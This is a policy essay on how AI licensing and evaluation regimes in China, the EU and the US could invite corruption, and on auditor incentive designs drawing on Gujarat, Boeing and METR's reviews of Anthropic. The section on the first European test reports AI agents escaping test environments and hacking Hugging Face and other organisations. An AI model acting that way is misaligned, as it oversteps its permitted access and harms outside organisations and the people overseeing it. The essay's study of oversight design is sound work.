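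Apple's experience is the best reason to suspect that politics affects the timing of approvals. It announced a partnership with Alibaba in February 2025 to offer AI on iPhones in China, but by June the applications had stalled at the CAC because of tensions with the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*. Apple completed its filing on 8 July 2026, after about 18 months of effort, according to *苹果智能入华，阿里百度赢麻* (2026) in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜.

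Beijing may have delayed the approval for its trade negotiations, or it may just have been examining American companies more closely. iDrop News' *US-China Trade War is Holding Back Apple Intelligence in China* notes that outsiders could not tell which. The CAC cleared six similar phone services in the same batch, including ones from Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung, so part of the delay may have come from working out how to review AI that runs on a phone.

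The approval brought a large commercial benefit to two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Baidu, which supply the models for Apple's Chinese service. But they benefited because China generally excludes foreign models, so Apple could not use ChatGPT or Gemini there. There is no sign that an official demanded this benefit as a condition of approving Apple's filing.

### China's draft export controls

China may soon also require licences to take AI technology abroad. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. They cited the danger of misuse (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

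The 40 additions are 14 bans and 26 restrictions, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Companies could still export restricted technologies with official approval, which leaves officials room to bargain, as with American chips.

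The draft covers running a restricted model on computers abroad but doesn't cover offering it to foreign customers over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This gives developers some protection from extraction. Suppose a Chinese developer expects $100 million in foreign sales, including $30 million from banks that insist on running the model themselves. An official who refuses the export licence can block only the $30 million, because the developer can still serve its other customers from China.

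Since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register some transfers in advance, and they must keep doing so until a final list takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Officials can turn registration into licensing by withholding their acceptance, as the AI filings show.

### What the European Commission can do after release

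Developers don't need a licence to release a general-purpose model in the EU, but the AI Act requires them to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that these extra duties apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

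The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

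The EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. An official who wanted an unrelated favour would therefore have to invent a violation that could hold up in court.

The courts offer less protection against an order to withdraw a model, because the order normally stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. If the case takes two years and the model loses 10% of its remaining value each month, about 92% of the value will be gone by the time the developer wins. The Act lets the Commission order such restrictions where "necessary and appropriate", which is a loose standard for so costly a measure. The Commission can also accept promises from a developer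 and make them binding. This is often a sensible way to fix a problem, but the developer must bargain under the threat of a restriction.

### The first European test

The Commission's first case may concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations in summer 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October.

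On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. None had opened by 6 December. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. In October, lawyers were already questioning how far the Act reached, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials rather than accidental escapes.

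So far the Commission has moved far more slowly than the US Commerce Department did against Fable 5. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, and five months later the Commission was still reading replies. This pace gives an official few chances to frighten a company into a quick concession, and both companies can keep selling their models in the meantime. If an agent were still attacking hospitals, this pace would be far too slow, and the Commission would have to use its power to restrict the model before it finished investigating.

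### Three systems side by side

| System | Written criteria | Time limit | Reasons | Appeal | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI filing | Detailed standard, but officials' own tests are unpublished | 30 working days for the simple filing, none in the measures for the harder one | Officials can ask for changes instead of refusing | Courts in principle, but often no refusal to challenge | Direct, and part of the test |
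| EU supervision | Duties in the AI Act, some of them vague | None for an investigation, but sales can continue | Required | EU courts | The Commission, a political body, decides |
| US practice in 2026 | Framework unpublished | 30 days before trusted partners get the model, none for public release | Hardly any in the Fable letter | Courts, under other laws | The White House and the Commerce Department decide |

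China's system shows that a written law is not enough to prevent rent extraction, because developers there can read a long standard and still depend on an official's unpublished test. The EU protects developers much better. It has independent courts and does not require approval before release, and the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters more. A careful supporter of licensing would want approval before release combined with published tests, firm deadlines and independent courts, but none of the three systems has all four.

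The EU is also more exposed to politics than its procedures suggest. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where both companies under scrutiny are based. Washington could press the Commission to drop a justified case, or the Commission could pursue a weak case to gain leverage in trade talks. Neither has visibly happened here. A court would be much better at stopping a weak case than at keeping a justified one from being dropped, because it is hard to sue the Commission for deciding not to investigate.

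### Why there is little evidence of extraction

There appears to be no public record of a bribe or political favour for an AI filing in China, or of an improper demand by a European Commission official enforcing the AI Act. The lack of EU cases means very little, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months and has not yet imposed a penalty under them.

The lack of bribery reports from China is also hard to interpret. ChinaTalk asked sellers about prices and paperwork but did not investigate bribery. Lawyers and agents who guide companies through the filing need good relations with officials, and a company that reported paying for a faster review would be admitting a crime.

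In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced Lu Wei, who had led the CAC until 2016, to 14 years in prison for taking 32 million yuan in bribes in several posts. His crimes predate the AI filings, so they are not evidence that anyone has sold a filing approval. But the public learned of them only after the Communist Party decided to investigate him. Mylan could take its complaint about American drug reviewers to Congress, whereas a Chinese start-up with a stalled filing has no independent legislature to turn to.

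## Can private evaluators certify AI without being bought?

One way to stop officials from selling AI approvals is to have private evaluators do the testing. Under several recent proposals, these evaluators would compete to certify AI developers, and the government would decide only who may be an evaluator. A minister could then no longer delay a developer's application until it agreed to build a data centre in a certain district. But the developer would usually choose and pay its evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Governments have already relied on similar arrangements for factories, aircraft and breast implants.

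### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a "regulatory market" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Each AI developer has to buy regulation from one of them but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on how well they achieve the public's goals, because the government sets that standard for all of them.

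Private certification could work where the government can see the outcome. If it wants fewer than ten cases of fraud per million users, it can count the cases and drop any private regulator whose clients exceed the limit. Rare disasters are much harder to monitor this way. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the careless regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the careful one. The government would have to examine the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to them. Hadfield and Clark (2023) accept in *Regulatory Markets* that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

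### The case against a single regulator

Ball (2025) makes the political argument for private certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The argument draws on public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with interests of their own. Ball shares the usual worry that AI companies would capture a central regulator, but he worries at least as much about groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A central regulator would give them all one place to lobby. For example, lawyers could ask it to require that a licensed lawyer check every contract an AI model drafts.

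Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such disputes in public. He also asks why people who value competition elsewhere accept a government monopoly on regulation.

This is a good argument against an agency with power over AI in general. It is weaker against an agency whose only power is to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, since a lawyers' association would have little to gain from lobbying it. Ball's complaint about funding applies to either agency. He notes that Congress has underfunded BIS, which enforces the chip export controls, even though both parties support the controls.

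Under his plan, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers that chose to join, and audit them once a year. Victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection would persuade developers to join, but it would also give them a reason to cheat to get certified. A developer that expected such lawsuits to cost $200 million a year would pay far more for a certificate than any audit costs.

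Ball foresees that developers might choose the most lenient body. If a body is negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection, even those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid a careless body. But suppose a lenient body saves a developer $30 million a year in testing, and the protection is worth $200 million. The developer will still prefer the lenient body unless it puts the chance of revocation above 15% a year. If that body certifies three of the five leading developers, the commission may also hesitate to revoke its licence and expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

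The plan also leaves officials some power to extract favours. Ball would give the commission an "absolute right to certify and decertify" private bodies, though he wants the law to limit it to judging their technical competence. An official who wants something from a developer could put pressure on its evaluator, perhaps by remarking, when the evaluator's licence is due for renewal, that it certified the developer surprisingly quickly. The evaluator is probably much smaller than the developer, with less money for lawyers. It would also lose less by giving in, because most of the harm would fall on the developer.

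### What became of California's SB 813

California considered a similar plan, SB 813, in 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. Under the March 2025 version, private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and developers would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm from certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

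Legislators removed this reward in stages. They first replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. They later dropped the presumption too (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The Assembly passed the final bill 67 to 6, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These evaluators may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

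The final law gives developers much less reason to buy a false certificate than the first version did, because a certificate brings no immunity and developers don't need one to release a model. They also have less reason to buy an honest one. That could change if insurers, large customers or juries come to expect an audit.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. A version of the bill summarised by CalMatters would stop auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing. That would rule out one obvious bribe, but an auditor could still hope for a job offer after the audit.

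Even with the ban on payment by results, an evaluator can have a financial reason to pass a model. Suppose it charges a developer $3 million a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years. It earns the same $3 million this year whether the model passes or fails, but failing the model could cost it the $12 million it expects over the following four years.

### Changing who pays the auditor

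Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had this problem despite fairly strict rules. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many choose and pay a private auditor. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, limits each team to 15 plants a year, and bars firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who submit inaccurate reports can lose their certification.

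Yet auditors and factory owners said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives.

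The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to hire these private auditors in two heavily polluted regions. In each region, the researchers randomly chose half the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. Plants in the new system had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. There was a 20% chance that an independent technical agency would arrive unannounced to repeat the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings.

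Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a figure far below it would have looked suspicious. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations. If plants' pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make the median plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

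Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the difference, rather than the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The plants in the new system got all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some nonrandomized evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They also note that the fixed fee prevents an assigned auditor from charging whatever the plant would pay to avoid a bad report.

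The experiment's back-checks would be hard to copy in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same place, but AI evaluators have no agreed test for loss of control that a second team could repeat. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other about that risk, they would have a reason to give the conventional answer instead of an honest one.

The other feature is a regulator that acts on what auditors find. The Gujarat regulator often penalised plants when it had evidence of a violation, so a truthful report gave a plant reason to clean up. An AI developer would have less reason to fix a problem if the regulator did nothing about a bad report.

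### Boeing's employees and PIP's inspectors

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led the plane's MCAS flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed Boeing employees to do much of the plane's certification work on its behalf.

A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported potential undue pressure.

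Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about the system.

Boeing's reviewers depended on Boeing for their pay and careers, and the FAA depended on Boeing to report important design changes. Hiring an outside firm to do the reviews would have solved the first problem but not the second.

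In the EU, the makers of many medical devices choose and pay a private "notified body" to certify the devices. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality system that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used to make its breast implants. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and deceived TÜV Rheinland by hiding the evidence before inspections.

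TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance. It did not test the implants or examine the business records that might have shown which silicone PIP was buying. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received them.

TÜV Rheinland's inspections were easy to fool, but none of this shows that it was lenient to keep a client. Still, a company that competes for manufacturers' business has little reason to choose more intrusive inspections. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. EU law has since required surprise audits at least once every five years.

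A surprise inspection of an AI model would be fairly cheap and could catch a developer that had sent evaluators a safer version than the one it sells. After release, the evaluator could open an ordinary customer account without telling the developer and repeat the tests.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's June 2026 framework includes several of the changes tried in Gujarat but makes most of them optional. Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review.

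The developer would normally choose the evaluator. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding and most generous evaluator. It suggests government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. The government or an industry fund could pay the evaluators, who might have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

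One of Anthropic's options would also give developers a reason to avoid weak evaluators. An agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing more models if its evaluator was not independent or qualified enough, or lacked time and access. The rule is useful, but the word "enough" leaves the agency discretion, and an official could threaten a developer by questioning its evaluator's qualifications.

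OpenAI's blueprint would require large developers to hire a private auditor every year. Government testers would examine models before release and could recommend changes, but they could not block a model. If they did not finish on time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

| System | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Does anyone check the evaluator's work? | What can follow a bad result? |
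|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | The plant | The plant | Hardly | A fine or closure |
| Gujarat's experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Yes, with surprise back-checks | A fine or closure |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | The state can suspend evaluators | Nothing automatic |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, or a random draw | The developer, an industry fund or the government | Possibly, through ratings | Fines or a ban on new releases |
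| OpenAI's yearly audit | The developer | The developer | Not specified | Left to Congress |

Developers have less reason to bribe an evaluator that cannot block their models. If refusal would cost a developer $1 billion, and a bad published report would cost it $50 million in lost customers, then removing the evaluator's power to refuse would reduce by 95% the most the developer would pay for a good result. But the evaluator would also be unable to stop a dangerous model. Khan considers this the weakest point in how OpenAI's design handles catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

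### When METR criticised Anthropic

An outside evaluator can criticise a developer even when it depends on the developer's cooperation. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, did so several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited.

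In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR published two more reports on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

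The reviewers could see this partly because they had read the private version of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version said the speed-up might well exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. An evaluator with only the public version could not have known how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

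The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but a company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result.

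As a partial safeguard, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was missing. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would also comment on whether a developer's redactions were appropriate, but they still could not publish confidential information. Khan goes further, suggesting that developers file an unredacted report with a regulator and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions.

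METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR depends more on access, because a developer that dislikes one review can decline the next. Anthropic still let METR in for a much longer visit three months after the criticism in May. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so other developers are willing to give METR access too.

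But none of METR's reviews could stop a release. A critical report may have embarrassed Anthropic, but a failed licensing test could cost a developer billions of dollars. METR's record is good evidence that an evaluator can be frank when it has little power, but weaker evidence that evaluators would stay frank if a model's release depended on their findings.

### Random assignment with three evaluators

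The Gujarat experiment drew on a competitive market of private auditors, but few organisations are qualified to assess a frontier model. Anthropic acknowledges that no mature system of independent AI evaluators exists yet.

Random assignment can help even when there are very few evaluators. Suppose there are three qualified evaluators. Two would pass a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the third, which is lax, would pass it 50% of the time. A developer free to choose would take a dangerous model to the lax evaluator, but a random draw would cut its chance of passing to about 23%. An evaluator also gains no future business by being lenient, however many evaluators there are, because the next draw does not depend on its verdict.

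But the developer must not be able to withdraw its model and draw another evaluator. In three draws, it would have about a 70% chance of getting the lax evaluator at least once.

Having only three evaluators causes other problems. A developer that cannot choose among them could try to win over all three with research grants, free computing power or jobs for their staff. Conflict-of-interest rules might also leave too few evaluators for a random draw. If one evaluator's director used to work for the developer and another's owns shares in it, only the third evaluator is eligible.

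Back-checks also become awkward if the three evaluators check one another's work, because each knows that the one it criticises this month may be checking it next month. In Gujarat, separate technical agencies did the back-checks. The government would also hesitate to drop a bad evaluator, since the other two would each have to take on 50% more work.

Money should not be the main obstacle to having more evaluators. METR's eleven-week review at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If five developers each needed a review of that size twice a year in each of the four risk areas in Anthropic's framework, the work would take about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or 24 people working full time. At $500,000 a person, they would cost $12 million a year, which is tiny compared with what frontier developers spend. It would be much harder to find people who understand frontier models and have no ties to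 the companies that make them.

Khan therefore asks whether the government should do the assessments itself. Private assessors are useful when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on developers for fees, and they could use classified information. Anthropic also thinks government evaluators could eventually supplement or replace private ones. But this would bring back the monopoly that Ball objects to, and an official could again delay an application until the developer offers something.

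It would probably be better for the government to test each model and for a randomly assigned private evaluator to publish a second opinion. An official who failed a safe model or passed a dangerous one in return for a favour would then have to explain why a published report disagreed. The private evaluator could not block the model, so the developer would not face a second veto. But the evaluator would be a useful check on officials only if they could not easily take away its licence.

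## Which rules limit extraction without weakening the safety standard?

Officials would have almost no opportunity to extract rents if an AI licence depended on one fixed test. Suppose the law bans any model that answers more than 60% of a published set of virology questions. An official then has no way to threaten a developer whose model scores 40%. But another developer could train its model to fail those questions while still helping with similar ones, and next year's worst danger may have nothing to do with virology. A law against any model that poses an "unreasonable risk" would cover both cases, but officials could use it to refuse almost any model.

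In *Controlling Corruption* (1988), the economist Robert Klitgaard gave a rough formula: corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Nobody can put real numbers into it, but it is a useful guide. An AI agency's monopoly stops developers from shopping around for a lenient office, and its discretion lets it respond to new dangers, so reducing either can make the public less safe. Increasing accountability poses much less risk to safety, because an official who has to explain a refusal can still refuse.

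### Rules that can change without singling anyone out

Published criteria make it harder for an official to invent an objection. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be before officials restrict a model, how much notice developers get and how they can appeal. Some technical details could stay classified. If those included the exact test questions, publishing the rest would reduce safety only slightly.

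Criteria also have to keep up with the technology. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows a compromise from banking called "guided discretion". Bank regulators compare lending with the size of the economy when deciding how much capital banks need. The figure does not bind them, but they have to address it in public. Mehta suggests a similar index of how fast capabilities are rising at the leading developers. Officials would review the reporting rules at least once a year and could revise them sooner if a new kind of danger appeared.

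Mehta's scheme is an untested proposal for a voluntary pilot, and it covers models that developers use internally, but the principle would work for licences too. For example, if the published criteria call for a 30-day review, an official who wants 90 days has to explain the extra 60. An honest official can do that, but one who is waiting for a donation has to invent a reason, which other experts can check.

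Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls, given the current state of risk assessment. That seems right, but those decisions can still be made public.

An equal treatment rule protects a developer that has annoyed the government. One of Anthropic's options would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards and forbid the agency to favour or punish a developer for unrelated reasons. Too literal a reading could delay action against a dangerous model. If an agency finds a serious flaw in one model and suspects it in four others, it should be able to stop the first model immediately. It could then have two weeks to test the other four and publish a comparison. That deadline would expose an official who had no intention of testing them.

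### Competing offices

Competition between permit offices reduces the monopoly power in Klitgaard's formula. If a developer can apply elsewhere, an official who demands a bribe loses the applicant.

A developer with a dangerous model can take it to another office too. If five honest offices each have a 10% chance of missing the danger, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that tries all five has about a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. If one office is lax or corrupt, the developer needs only that office's approval. Offices that depend on fees would also have a reason to become known for leniency.

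Governments could keep most of the benefit of competition between licensing offices by letting them compete only on speed. Every office would use the same test, and a developer could move its application once, before it knew the result. A refusal would bind every office if a second office could reproduce the finding of danger. An official who delayed an application could lose it to another office, but a developer could not keep trying offices until one approved the application by mistake.

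### Making an honest report worth more than a bribe

Published criteria are little help when the inspector and the developer both want to hide a failure. Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the worker wants hidden, and can conceal it but cannot forge it. The owner can prevent the worker from buying the supervisor's silence by offering a reward for the evidence worth at least as much as any bribe the worker would offer.

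Suppose an evaluator finds proof of a danger that would cost a developer $50 million to fix. The developer would pay up to $50 million to hide the proof. But it has to disguise the payment, perhaps as a consulting job, and the evaluator values each dollar spent this way at only 40 cents. The largest bribe is therefore worth $20 million to the evaluator, and a slightly larger reward for reporting the proof would beat it. If evaluators find such proof in one model out of 20, the rewards would cost about $1 million per model evaluated.

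The reward gets expensive when the developer has more to lose. If the proof would cost the developer $1 billion in lost sales, the reward would have to be $400 million, which no legislature would pay. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole extended the theory to regulatory agencies in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, an agency can help a firm by hiding evidence that the firm's costs are low. Congress can reward the agency for honesty, but it can also change the firm's contract so that the firm earns less when the evidence is hidden. That makes collusion less attractive, but it also gives the firm less reason to cut its costs.

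An AI agency could reduce a developer's potential loss by restricting only the dangerous feature until the developer fixed it. If the loss fell from $1 billion to $100 million, the necessary reward would fall to $40 million. Safety could suffer if the same flaw affected features that stayed on sale.

Limits on job moves make a promised job less valuable as a bribe. An official who cannot join a developer for two years after deciding its application has to trust an unwritten promise for that long, and the developer has little reason to keep it. If this cut the value to the official of each promised dollar from 40 cents to 20, the reward needed to outweigh the bribe would halve. But few people understand frontier models, and a broad ban would make them harder for the agency to hire. The ban should cover only the companies whose applications the official handled, and the agency could pay part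 of the official's salary during the wait.

Tirole assumes that the supervisor cannot forge evidence. If an evaluator can exaggerate a danger, it could extort money from a safe developer by threatening to report one and collect the reward. A government should therefore pay only for dangers that another team can reproduce. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common pool would also help, since a developer could not reward leniency with future business.

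The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier models, contains two useful protections against collusion. The bill would require evaluators to send each assessment to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not read a bad report first and pay for a better one. It would also require the government to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives evaluators whose business depends on the licence a reason to report honestly, at no cost to the government.

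Whistleblower protection makes a secret deal riskier. If five employees know about a bribe and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will. Raising each person's chance to 20% would raise the chance of at least one report to 67%. Anthropic would require developers to have anonymous internal channels for reporting safety concerns, and would ban retaliation against people who report in good faith. The risk to safety is small, although some reports will be wrong and a careless one could reveal how to misuse a model.

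Developers and agency staff should be able to report an official's improper demand to an independent inspector or to Congress. Reporting would be less useful against extraction if complaints went to the agency where that official works.

### Reasons, records and fixed fees

Written reasons make a dishonest refusal harder to defend and give a court something to review. Londoño's paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), opposes licensing AI as the FDA licenses drugs, but argues that informal clearance can be even worse because nobody knows the standard or how to appeal. This is a good argument for procedure even if one disagrees with Londoño about licensing. In an emergency, an official could give brief reasons first and full ones within a few days. Details that would help attackers exploit a flaw could go in a classified annex.

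A public log of contacts would address demands that officials leave out of their written reasons. The agency would publish the date, participants and subject of every conversation about a pending application, including calls from the White House, members of Congress and competitors. An aide could still mention a data centre in the minister's district, but would have to explain why they were calling. Officials could delay publishing entries that described a security flaw, so researchers could still report flaws safely. The log would not stop people from using private phones unless hiding a contact carried a penalty.

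Fees should depend on the work a review requires, not on the value of the permit. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee follows this rule, since it would cover only the cost of running the register. A fixed fee stops an official from asking for 15% of revenue, but it can leave the agency short of money if reviews become harder. Congress could let the agency update a public price list once a year, with the same prices for everyone.

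### What should happen when the deadline passes?

A deadline makes it harder for officials to take payment for ending a delay, but the law also has to specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Automatic approval would protect developers best, because an official could not hold up a model by doing nothing.

Treating an agency's silence as approval could cost the public more than waiting for a decision. Suppose an agency needs another 60 days to finish a review, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $100 billion in harm and that the review would find. The expected harm from approving the model now is $1 billion. If each day of delay costs the developer and its customers $10 million, waiting costs $600 million. Waiting is better by $400 million, so silence should not count as approval.

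The answer changes if the chance of disaster is below 0.6%, or if the review needs more than 100 days. It also changes if the review would catch less than 60% of dangerous flaws, since the extra time would then prevent less than $600 million in expected harm. For a minor update to an approved model, the chance of disaster might be only 0.01%. The expected harm would then be $10 million, the same as the cost of one day's delay, so automatic approval would be sensible.

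For more dangerous models, if the agency missed its deadline, the case could move to a second group of reviewers. The agency would refund the fee and publish an explanation, and the model would stay off the market until the second group decided. An official who wanted a favour could cause a short delay but would lose control of the outcome. The second group would need its own staff and budget, or the official's bosses could delay it as well.

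Even a good deadline can lead to rushed decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, but the concern is still reasonable. An AI licensing agency should be able to extend a review once if it publishes a list of the unfinished tests and a new date.

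### What the American proposals would do

Anthropic's June framework lists optional "safeguards against overreach", one of which would require the agency to go to court before it could fine a developer or stop a model. In an emergency the agency could act first, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. This makes a corrupt official's threat much less valuable. If a judge would uphold an improper $1 billion restriction only one time in ten, a developer would pay at most $100 million to avoid it, plus what it would save in legal costs. How much this reduces safety depends on how quickly judges can understand the evidence.

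Another option would restrict the agency too much by letting it act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. One listed violation is a finding of significant danger by the developer or evaluator. If the two hid the danger together, officials who discovered it could only argue that the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or lacked time or access. It would be safer to let the agency act on its own tests when a second laboratory can reproduce them.

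Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would let the government block training and internal use as well as release. It proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland). Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes the result as close to a licence to train. Like any approval before training, it would reduce holdup only if the agency also settled the terms of release at that stage.

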